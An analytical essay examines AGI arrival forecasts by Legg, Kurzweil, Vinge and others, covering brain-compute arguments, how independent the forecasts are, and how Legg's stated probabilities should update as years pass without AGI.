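In his 2009 forecast, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). He expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, even if growth slowed a little. The forecast contains no estimate of the brain's processing power, but a machine of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, Kurzweil's figure for a brain, was due in just over a year. By Kurzweil's estimate, the largest computers were therefore about to match a brain's processing power and would have fifty times as much in 2020.

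Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He still thought faster computers would help by making it easier to search for good algorithms and letting inefficient ones work.

Legg was optimistic about algorithms because of the brain's design. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses *temporal difference learning*, in which a learner keeps adjusting its prediction of future reward as new information arrives. Researchers already used the same method in machines. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand this kind of learning in the brain within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. He thought each such hint sharply narrowed the range of designs an AGI builder had to search.

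The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was the hard part. Legg doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, from methods such as *deep belief networks*, an early kind of many-layered neural network. If that took until 2019, about six years would be left before his most likely year, 2025. He did not explain why six years should be enough to turn the parts into a complete system, so the last step was a judgement, as it was for Kurzweil.

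In 2023, Legg gave Patel a different account of his reasoning. He said he had formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, which persuaded him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would make *scalable* algorithms, which keep improving when given more computation and data, increasingly valuable, so people would have strong reasons to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He also reasoned that during the 2020s it should become possible to train models on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would start to happen then.

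The threshold in this later version is a quantity of data, not a number of operations per second. Legg did not mention it in the 2009 post, and the evidence that he reasoned this way in 2001 is his own memory.

### Does the brain's computing power matter at all?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the brain's processing power does not determine how much an artificial design will need. The essay is a dialogue, and he made up most of Moravec's lines, so some of the replies are his guesses at what Moravec would have said.

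In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of AGI depends on three things. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what researchers know about building minds, and R(K) the computing power they need to build an AGI with that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can plot available computing power (H), but they have no graph of knowledge about AI (K) and know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI would require at a given level of knowledge (R). The brain-compute argument avoids this problem by replacing R(K(t)) with a constant, the brain's processing power, and taking the year when H reaches it as the date for AGI. Yudkowsky agrees that H and R must eventually meet, since H rises and R falls as knowledge grows, but he denies that anyone can tell when by measuring the brain.

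Yudkowsky compares the argument to one about electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, while a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel some work that a chip could do far more efficiently in sequence. He is confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses, though people who understood it badly might need far more.

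A defender of Moravec can answer that the exact processing requirement hardly matters. In the dialogue, the fictional Moravec says an error of three orders of magnitude would shift his date by only about ten years. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec is still arguing about the wrong facts. When another character proposes a much wider range, from ten million to ten quintillion operations per second, Yudkowsky adds that such a wide range is easier to hit by coincidence. His reply to Moravec seems right in principle, but it matters less when the forecast is less precise. If an AGI needed a thousand times the brain's processing power, it would arrive 10 to 20 years later, which is a serious error for someone who has named a single year but not for someone who has said "this century".

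Some choices of biological quantity still change the date by many decades, though. Yudkowsky recalls a forecaster who counted all the computation that evolution had used in producing the human brain, and got around 10⁴³ operations. A machine with the capacity Kurzweil assigns to the brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in a year. Doing evolution's work in one year would require a machine 64 doublings faster, which means a wait of 64 to 128 years. Both numbers come from biology, and a forecaster has to decide which one is relevant before using it to calculate a date.

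The fictional Moravec also argues that evolution is blind, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution needed should be able to build an intelligence without much difficulty. Yudkowsky objects that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. The real Moravec had an answer to this, which was that AI researchers rarely had supercomputers. By his account, the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. On his scale, 1 MIPS was barely enough for an insect, so the slow progress was roughly what he would have expected.

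The best reply to Yudkowsky is that available computing power determines when methods start to work. Moravec gave examples from the 1980s and 1990s. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, using descriptions of letter shapes that people had written. Past 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Legg made a similar point about incentives: as computing gets cheaper, researchers have more reason to look for methods that exploit it and more means to test them. Knowledge (K) grows faster when there is more computing (H) to experiment with, so forecasters can learn something about K from a graph of H.

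The reply supports using hardware trends, but not treating the brain's computing power as the threshold for AGI. Moravec's examples show that particular methods became practical at particular speeds, not that general intelligence becomes practical at 10¹⁴ operations per second rather than at 10¹¹ or 10²⁰. That conclusion requires assuming that engineers and evolution are about equally good, to within a few orders of magnitude, at turning computation into intelligence. Moravec's comparison of the retina with vision programs is some evidence for this, but only for one small and unusually well understood part of the brain.

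Kurzweil can answer the objection in a way that Moravec cannot. If engineers copied the brain's methods, its processing power would be a sensible guide to what the copy needs, just as its 20 watts would be a sensible guide to the power needs of a machine built from neurons. But his date then depends on the progress of brain science, and a forecaster who expects AI to come from other research cannot use the same defence. Legg's 2009 forecast largely avoids the objection, since he used no figure for the brain and agreed that algorithms were the main question. But he also gave a 90% probability that the date would fall within a range of only 18 years, which required him to know a good deal about how quickly researchers would find those algorithms.

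In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more elaborate forecast of this kind, using several biological quantities to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She found a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says she was right that scaling up computation would drive progress, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Kurzweil's far cruder calculation, which included nine unexplained years for software, had given a date more than twenty years before Cotra's median.

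## Are the three dates independent of one another?

If three people separately work out nearly the same year, their agreement is some reason to believe it, but if they all used the same argument, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Forecasts are *independent* when a mistake in one gives no reason to expect mistakes in the others. People who know one another can still make independent forecasts, as long as their dates rest on different assumptions.

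Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all reasoned from the growth of computing power, and their citations show that this was no coincidence. But the citations mostly show them taking general ideas from one another, and only occasionally anything that would determine a specific year.

### Good's explosion and Moravec's curve

Vinge, in 1993, and Legg, in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, both quoted the same passage from I. J. Good's 1965 paper, in which Good predicts an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines. Neither took his date from Good, who thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge also quoted that prediction, while it could still come true, but Legg, writing after the century had ended, left it out.

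Vinge cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for both the hardware trend and the estimate of when computers would match the brain. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick recounts a lecture in which Vinge spoke about closing the gap between brains and computers. Broderick explains that if hardware a hundred or a thousand times better than existing machines could imitate a human mind, this would happen between 2005 and 2030. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, so at one to two years per doubling from 1993, it would arrive between 2003 and 2013. The years from 2013 to 2030 must allow for something else, such as slower progress or a brain more powerful than assumed.

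Vinge had been writing about enhanced minds long before Moravec's book. The thirty sources he lists include his own 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and a 1983 magazine column. Kurzweil is not on the list, although his first book had come out three years earlier. There is no sign that Kurzweil influenced Vinge's range.

### What Kurzweil borrowed

Kurzweil's earliest reported range for when a machine would pass the Turing test, 2020 to 2070, dates from 1990, so it cannot have come from Vinge's essay. He might have read the essay before settling on 2029, but most of the clear evidence of a connection is from later. His website republished the essay as *What is the Singularity?*, and the title of his 2005 book used the word "singularity", which Vinge had popularised and traced to the mathematician John von Neumann. Kurzweil seems to have borrowed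 the word from Vinge but not the dates, since he gave it a different meaning and attached it to 2045.

Kurzweil's connection with Moravec is closer. By 2001 he was discussing Moravec's view of how much computation an efficient brain simulation would need. In the acknowledgements of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he thanked Moravec for expertise in AI and robotics, and Broderick for expertise on the singularity. Moravec also extended the growth curve of computing back to machines built before the integrated circuit in his 1998 book, and Kurzweil did the same in a book a year later.

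In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that during the 1990s he gathered data on the acceleration of information technologies and refined his own mathematical models of it. His curve is a useful check on Moravec's data, since two people who plot the same century of calculating machines should get roughly the same curve. But it doesn't test the assumption they shared, that the curve is a good guide to when machines will become intelligent. If that assumption is wrong, both men's forecasts will be unreliable for the same reason.

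By 2005 Vinge and Kurzweil were drawing on each other's work. Vinge's references for his talk that year include Good, Moravec and Kurzweil's new book, and he cited Moravec and Kurzweil for their hopeful accounts of a slow transition. His later statements about the singularity are therefore less independent of Kurzweil than his 1993 forecast was.

### Similar forecasts without a known link

Forecasters can also reach similar dates without reading one another. Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that made AI a research field, guessed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that hardware with the brain's computing power would cost $10 million. He expected the cost to halve about every four years, reaching $10,000 in 2025. In the mid-1980s Moravec made nearly the same forecast, expecting a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020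 or 2030.

Solomonoff also described a feedback loop like the one Kurzweil later made famous. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including any machines as capable as its human members, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on such machines. He set the human community at c = 1 and wrote:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers to the community. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. When the two equations are combined, c reaches infinity in a finite time.

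By his figures, ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost $100 million in 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, c would become infinite about 11 years later, around 2036. He thought the infinity meant that the equations would stop being valid, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those years. Kurzweil's double exponential grows very fast but never becomes infinite, so the two models differ mathematically even though they share an idea.

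Neither Vinge in 1993 nor Legg in his thesis cites Solomonoff's 1985 essay. The omission is more surprising in Legg's case, because his thesis builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction and cites his 1964 and 1978 papers. Legg and Solomonoff also both thought the main obstacle was a missing theory or algorithm. Legg may well have known the essay, but that is a guess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also started from estimates of the brain's processing power. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He wrote the first version in 1997, two years before Kurzweil published his 2029 date. Bostrom was more cautious than Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg, giving superintelligence by 2033 a probability below one half.

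These cases suggest that the brain-compute argument tends to produce dates in the early twenty-first century, whoever uses it. A forecaster who used it could reach a date near 2030 without copying anyone's, but that date would not be independent of others based on the same argument.

### From Kurzweil to Legg

Legg himself described the clearest link between the dates. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he traced his view to reading, around 2001, the book in which Kurzweil had published the 2029 forecast.

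The chronology leaves some doubt. Legg had earlier dated his prediction to 1999, the year the book came out. If that is right, he either read the book almost immediately or arrived at 2025 without it. His thesis cites an edition from 2000, which fits the later recollection slightly better, but he may have first read a different copy.

Legg's thesis also drew on Kurzweil to estimate the brain's computing power. Citing Moravec and Kurzweil, Legg multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by about 100 firings per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. The Moravec paper that Legg cited gave a figure a hundred times lower. Legg was in effect using Kurzweil's method, with half of Kurzweil's rate for each connection. He added that if the estimate were a hundred times too low, a powerful enough computer would arrive only ten years later. Kurzweil had made much the same argument in reply to Edward Rothstein.

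Legg did not accept all of Kurzweil's claims, however. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had always been a bit sceptical that computing grows double exponentially. After assembling his own supercomputer data, he saw some evidence of such growth but doubted that it would last much longer.

Legg also belonged to a group of researchers who took AGI seriously when few others did. One of them was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who has also predicted AGI in the late 2020s. *A note on AGI as concept and as …* (2022), a blog post, quotes Goertzel's recollection that he emailed friends in about 2002 to ask for book title ideas, and that Legg, who had previously worked for him, proposed *artificial general intelligence*. Goertzel later co-edited a volume in which Legg published a collection of definitions of intelligence.

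Legg therefore worked for Goertzel around the time he was forming his view of AGI, or shortly before. People who work together and read the same books are likely to share assumptions, so Goertzel's date is only weak support for Legg's, though this does not show that either man influenced the other's date.

### The argument under Legg's post

An exchange in the comments on Legg's 2009 post bears directly on independence. Carl Shulman objected that people with comparable knowledge did not share Legg's dates, and Legg replied that the few suitable people he had asked roughly agreed with him.

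One of Legg's requirements for the people he asked was an interest in "singularity type things" such as the exponential growth of computing. People with that interest have probably already accepted much of the case for an early date. Legg conceded that there was quite likely a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who studies all these subjects.

He did have access to some opinions that outsiders didn't hear. He told another commenter that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept AGI out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks. A survey of published views would have missed these people. But because they had chosen to work on AGI, they were probably more optimistic about it than equally knowledgeable researchers who had chosen something else.

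Legg gave little weight to Shulman's counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum, because he expected little from cognitive science. Shulman said Tenenbaum also had strong expertise in AI and neuroscience. When Shulman asked Legg how much exposure he had had to cognitive science, Legg said not much. Some people had once sent him a few papers, and he had usually found the work shaky and speculative.

That is a weak reason to discount an expert. Legg could have been right that cognitive science would contribute little and still been too confident about when machine learning would succeed. Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly useful for AGI. Legg answered with examples of what researchers had learned from the brain about learning from rewards, but such findings can help with design without showing how long the remaining work will take.

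Tim Tyler, another commenter, offered support by pointing out that his own estimate from October 2008 appeared to agree with Legg's "to the year". In *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler drew a probability curve that peaks around 2025, as Legg's does. Tyler's curve is for superintelligence, an agent vastly smarter than a human in most domains, rather than the roughly human-level AGI in Legg's forecast. The two forecasts are still close, though, because Tyler expected superintelligence soon after human-level machines.

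Tyler had rejected several of the usual arguments about software. He answered Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome by saying that even a design small enough to fit on a CD-ROM left far too many possibilities to search. He also thought that reverse-engineering the brain might take until well after 2050. He preferred to follow machines' scores on intelligence tests, especially the board game go. But in a 1997 survey he reproduced, experts' dates for a world-champion go program ranged from 2005 to 3000.

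None of this explains why his curve peaks in 2025. The most definite dates in his argument are for hardware. He expected supercomputers to match the brain around 2010 and desktop machines to do so around 2020, and he credited one of the first such estimates to Moravec. He and Legg may therefore agree mostly because both looked at the same trend and added a few years for software.

### What is the agreement worth?

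A second forecaster's agreement is valuable only if he would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose a forecaster working alone has a 60% chance of choosing the late 2020s if that period is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. His choice is three times as likely if the period is right, which gives a *likelihood ratio* of 3. Someone who simply repeats a date from a book would choose it either way, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Legg falls between these cases because he took premises from Kurzweil but did his own thinking about algorithms.

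There is a simple formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of several forecasts. Suppose that n forecasts are equally reliable, that their errors each have variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

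m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors in the three forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent ones. The 0.8 is illustrative, because nobody can measure the correlation from three forecasts of a single event. A correlation of 0.8 means that about four-fifths of the variance in each forecaster's error comes from something all three share, such as their reliance on the hardware trend. If each forecast typically misses by ten years, averaging three independent ones cuts the typical miss to 5.8 years, but with a correlation of 0.8 averaging cuts it only to 9.3.

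| Correlation between errors | Three forecasts count as | Five forecasts count as | Unlimited forecasts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Goertzel's and Tyler's forecasts are as closely related to the other three as those are to one another, adding them raises the effective number of independent forecasts only from 1.15 to 1.19. A single forecaster who used a different argument would add much more. The shared argument may still be right, and so may everyone who used it, but counting them doesn't show whether the argument is right.

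### Where the forecasts could fail separately

The correlation between the three forecasts is probably well below 1, because they depended on different developments. If brain scanning had stalled, Kurzweil's route to the software would have failed, but Legg's would have been largely unaffected. Vinge could have been right through brain interfaces or biology even if AI research had made little progress. But if computers had stopped improving for a long time, all three forecasts would have suffered. Their errors about hardware should therefore be closely related, more so than their errors about software.

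The three dates are also for different events, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if they were all for the same event.

Legg has the best claim to separate evidence, because he worked on the technical problem himself and drew on findings that didn't come from Kurzweil or Moravec. For his thesis, he tested a new version of temporal difference learning that sets its own learning rate, and it matched or beat the standard method in most of his experiments. In 2009, at the Gatsby Unit, he learned that the brain seems to switch between learning with a model of the world and learning without one, which he took as another hint about how to build an AGI.

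But Legg did this work years after he had chosen 2025. His research could have given him reasons to abandon the date, so his still finding it plausible is some evidence in its favour, though weaker than if he had derived the date from the research. He had also written in his thesis that the timing of a breakthrough in theoretical approaches to AI was "impossible to predict". His technical work gave him independent grounds for thinking that AGI was possible, but much weaker grounds for expecting it in the 2020s.

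## Can a date that never moves be well calibrated?

In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same figure in 2023 and in December 2025. Because less time remained with each forecast, the same 50% implied a higher chance per year. In 2011, with about seventeen years left until the end of 2028, it implied about 4% a year. By October 2023, with just over five years left, it implied about 12% a year, and by December 2025 about 20%. In November 2026 he revised his forecast to 65% before 2028, which implies about 60% a year.

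A forecaster who keeps the same predicted date as it approaches is becoming more optimistic about the remaining years. Whether that optimism is justified depends on what he has learned in the meantime.

### What an empty year does to a forecast

*Updating on non-arrival* means shifting probability to later years because an expected event has not yet happened. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, illustrate it with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Let L₀ be the initial probability that it is in the desk, n the number of drawers, and i the number already searched without success. Then:

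probability that the letter is in the desk = L₀(n − i)/(n − iL₀)

probability that it is in the next drawer = L₀/(n − iL₀)

After four empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67%, and after seven it falls to 33%. The probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then to 33%. Someone waiting for AGI can likewise become less sure that it will arrive within a given period, yet think it more likely than before to arrive in the next year.

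Vinge's range fits this model if each of the 26 calendar years from 2005 to 2030 is a drawer. He gave no probabilities, but suppose he was 80% sure of the range and thought every year in it equally likely. If no superhuman intelligence exists by the end of 2026, 22 drawers are empty, and the probability that it arrives in the remaining four years is 38%. If he had started at 90%, that probability would be 58%.

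Each year that passes without AGI should lower a forecaster's confidence more if the forecast gave that year more probability, so a narrow forecast loses credibility quickly once its central years have passed. Commenters in a 2011 online discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, worked out several cases, all starting from 90% confidence that AI of this kind is possible. If its arrival is equally likely at any time from 2000 to 2100, half a century without it lowers that confidence only to about 82%. But if the forecaster expects it around 2050, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, confidence falls to 17% if it hasn't arrived by 2070.

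The median moves too, and its speed follows from the *hazard rate*, the chance of arrival per year given that the event has not happened yet. If h(t) is the hazard rate now and h(m) is the rate the forecaster expects at the median date, then with no other news:

years the median moves per year of waiting = h(t)/h(m)

Early in a forecast like Legg's, the current hazard is close to zero and the median hardly moves. If the hazard is constant, the median moves one year later every year.

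The median date of a forecast can also move back by more than a year for each year that passes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success the following year. The chance of k more failures is 65/(65 + k), so the median wait is another 65 years. Each further failure moves the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the failure is evidence that the problem is harder than it seemed.

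Davidson rejected this simple version because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Starting from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then allowed for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, which gave a central estimate of about 8%. When he defined a trial as a given percentage increase in computing power, recent years held a disproportionate share of the trials, so the long wait since 1956 is weaker evidence against AGI in the 2020s than it looks. Davidson concluded that a very low probability of AGI by 2036 would have to rest mainly on an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

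### Legg's 2011 curve with no news added

Legg's log-normal forecast of 31 December 2011 is detailed enough to update by calculation. Assume that he measured the wait from the start of 2012. The median is then about 2026.9, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, is about 0.37. (If he meant the middle of each year, the median would be about half a year later.)

By October 2023, 11.8 years had passed, and the original curve had put 26% of its probability before that point. The new median is the date when that curve reaches 63%, which is the 26% plus half of the remaining 74%. It reaches 63% after 16.9 years, at about 2028.9. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way, and the only new information in each is that AGI has not arrived.

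| Date | Median | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 | Legg's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2012 | 2026.9 | 57% | 64% | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | 2028.9 | 42% | 51% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 2030.4 | 26% | 37% | 50% by 2028 |
| Late November 2026 | 2031.2 | 15% | 28% | About 65% before 2028 |

The second row is surprising because, if "by 2028" included the whole of that year, Legg's 50% in October 2023 was almost exactly what his old curve implied after nearly twelve years without AGI. He seemed to have kept his date, but 2028 was his mean in 2011 and his median in 2023. The years without AGI had moved the median of his old curve to where its mean used to be. On this reading, everything else he had learned about AI since 2011 had no net effect on his forecast.

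Legg's answers to the emailed questionnaire of 2011 lead to a different conclusion. Counting from the start of 2012 to the end of each year he named, his 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 7, 17 and 39 years away. Each wait is a little over twice the one before, so these answers also lie close to a log-normal curve, though one nearly twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. As years passed without AGI, its median would have moved to about 2034 by October 2023 and to nearly 2037 by December 2026. A forecaster who started with this curve and still said 2028 in 2023 must have seen considerable evidence that AGI would arrive sooner.

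### How much news does 65% require?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the news would have to favor arrival before 2028 over arrival later. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In late November 2026 the blog curve gives a 15% chance of arrival before 2028, or odds of 0.178 to 1. Legg's 65% means odds of 1.86 to 1, so the ratio is about 10. With the questionnaire's figures the chance is only 7%, and the ratio is about 24.

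Some of this revision might come from an easier target instead of evidence. Legg may have had full AGI in mind in 2011 and minimal AGI in 2026. The Decoder reports that he expects three to six years between the two. If the 2011 curve was for full AGI and minimal AGI comes four and a half years earlier, the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 rises only from 15% to 18%, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 8. The effect is small because an easier target should also have arrived sooner, and by Legg's account in December 2025 it had not. If the gap is as short as he thinks, the change in definition cannot explain most of the revision.

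A ratio of 10 would require strong evidence, and most of what happened up to late 2026 would be equally unsurprising whether AGI were due in 2027 or 2030. On the untouched curve, 58% of the probability after 2027 lies in the five years from 2028 to 2032. Even if recent progress had ruled out every date after 2032, without helping to distinguish among the remaining years, the chance of AGI before 2028 would still be only 24%.

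Legg needed evidence about the next thirteen months in particular to reach 65%. He may have had it, since a chief scientist at a leading AI company can see unreleased systems, and someone with a definite list of missing abilities can watch systems acquire them. Without such evidence, the figure is difficult to derive from his 2011 curve, though he could have concluded that the curve's whole shape was wrong.

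### Beliefs with no predictable drift

A rational forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise a probability on average, or to lower it. If he did, he should change it now. Writing πₜ for his probability today and πₜ₊₁ for his probability after the next piece of evidence, the rule is:

E[πₜ₊₁] = πₜ

He may still be able to guess which way his estimate will move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. That person will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that their confidence will collapse completely, so the expected change is zero.

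Waiting for AGI works in a similar way. At the start of 2012, someone who held Legg's curve would have given AGI a 26% chance of arriving by October 2023, with an average arrival date of about 2021.6 in that case. In the other 74% of cases, their mean date would move to about 2030.3. The weighted average of those two dates is still 2028, so the mean isn't expected to drift. But forecasters who are still waiting are in the 74%, so their date should move later unless other news offsets the shift.

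The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the no-drift rule into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2021. They measure the *uncertainty* of a yes-or-no belief as π(1 − π), where π is the probability assigned to "yes". Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in the belief. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A lot of movement without growing certainty is therefore suspicious, and so is becoming very sure with hardly any movement.

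Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to zero, and movement is 1/16. These cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty the tosses remove.

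The general result follows from one line of algebra. For a single change in belief, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals:

(2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

The first factor is already fixed when the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero, so the whole expression averages zero.

Legg's published record passes the test perfectly. Ignoring the ambiguity over whether he included 2028, his probabilities were 50%, 50%, 50% and 65%. The movement is 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty also fell by 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275. But this isn't evidence in his favour, because at a belief of 50% the factor (2πₜ − 1) is zero, so he would have passed just as perfectly by jumping to 5% or 99%. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test can never detect a mistake in updating from an even chance, which is the probability Legg held for fifteen years.

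The test also can't show that a forecaster is irrational from a single series of beliefs with very little movement. In the paper's example, a politician has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and any gaffe would lose the election. As the days pass without one, an observer's confidence in victory rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. Every step is correct, but together they count as almost no movement under the test's measure. A person who ignores a piece of evidence also passes, because neither the belief nor its uncertainty changes. The test therefore can't show whether Legg weighed every new result or ignored them all.

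A date given without a measure of uncertainty is even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, steady or erratic, could come from a rational person if we don't know how uncertain that person was. So this method can't show whether Kurzweil updated well on his 2029 date. If he had published a standard deviation with the date in 1999 and again in 2024, we could compare the change in his date with the change in his uncertainty.

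The comparison is possible in principle for Legg's curve. The expected squared change in the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. The variance of a log-normal wait is the squared mean times (e^(σ²) − 1), which here is 16² × 0.148 ≈ 38, so the standard deviation is about 6.2 years. Suppose that over ten years Legg had learned enough to reduce the standard deviation to 2 years. The variance would have fallen by 34, so he should have expected his mean date to move by nearly six years if he learned everything at once, or by about 1.8 years at each of ten equal steps. His mean could have stayed at 2028 while he became that much more certain, but he should not have counted on it.

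Legg's published figures don't show him becoming more certain in the first two years. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he planned to spend most of 2010 studying possible machine substitutes for the brain's cortex and hoped to have a clearer picture by his next annual review. At the end of 2011, his mode and mean had not changed. He may have learned a lot about the cortex by then, but an unchanged curve is consistent with having learned little about the date.

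A forecaster who revises less than most may be revising the right amount. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much on average.

### Did good news keep cancelling the passing years?

Legg's 2011 curve put less than 5% of its probability before 2020, so eight years without AGI would have moved the median by only four months, from 2026.9 to about 2027.3. His own curve therefore made it easy to keep his forecast through the 2010s, which some people admire him for doing. Changing it because AGI had not arrived by 2015 would have been a mistake.

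Even progress that Legg expected should have raised his estimate, because he could not have been sure it would happen. In 2009 he expected machine learning to supply a substitute for the cortex within ten years. Suppose he was 80% confident of this, and gave AGI by the end of 2028 a 75% chance if the methods arrived on time and a 20% chance if they did not. His overall estimate would then have been 64% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20%), which matches his 2011 curve. Once he saw the methods succeed, he should have raised it to 75%, before lowering it for the years that had passed without AGI.

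On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Legg recalled that ImageNet, the image-recognition competition in which deep learning broke through in 2012, had drawn investment into the field, and that DeepMind's go-playing program AlphaGo had changed some people's minds. He also thought it had become possible to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, as he had expected to happen in the 2020s, and he called this "the first unlocking step". When asked for the most likely reason AGI might not arrive by 2029, he could not name one and said that all the problems looked solvable with some years of research.

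Alongside his 2011 curve, Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary versions of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato, one model that handled images, text, video games and robot movements, came in 2022. A delay of about three years in an intermediate step is a reason to move the final date later, though not necessarily by three years.

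Still, if Legg's 50% covered all of 2028, the blog curve implies that the news from 2012 to 2023 was neutral overall, which is hard to believe. Other forecasters moved a long way. According to the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), a weak source for the exact figures, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction-pooling website Metaculus went from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026, with large shifts after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Legg had less reason to move than these forecasters, because he had already expected much of what surprised them, but he still had some. If the evidence by October 2023 had favoured arrival by the end of 2028 by only two to one, he should have put the chance at about 67%.

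Legg's 50% in October 2023 therefore looks too low for someone who had held the blog curve since 2011, but it fits the questionnaire better. On the questionnaire's figures, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 had fallen to 29% by that month, and evidence favouring arrival by 2.4 to one would have brought it back to 50%. The questionnaire is probably the better starting point for defending Legg's updating, even though it makes his later 65% harder to explain.

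The passing years mattered more after 2023, when Legg's curve reached the years where its probability was most concentrated. Each year without AGI then moved its median about eight months later. To remain at 50% in December 2025, he needed evidence since 2011 with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.7 if his deadline was the end of 2028, or about 2.9 if it was the end of 2027. AI progress over those years could easily have provided that much evidence.

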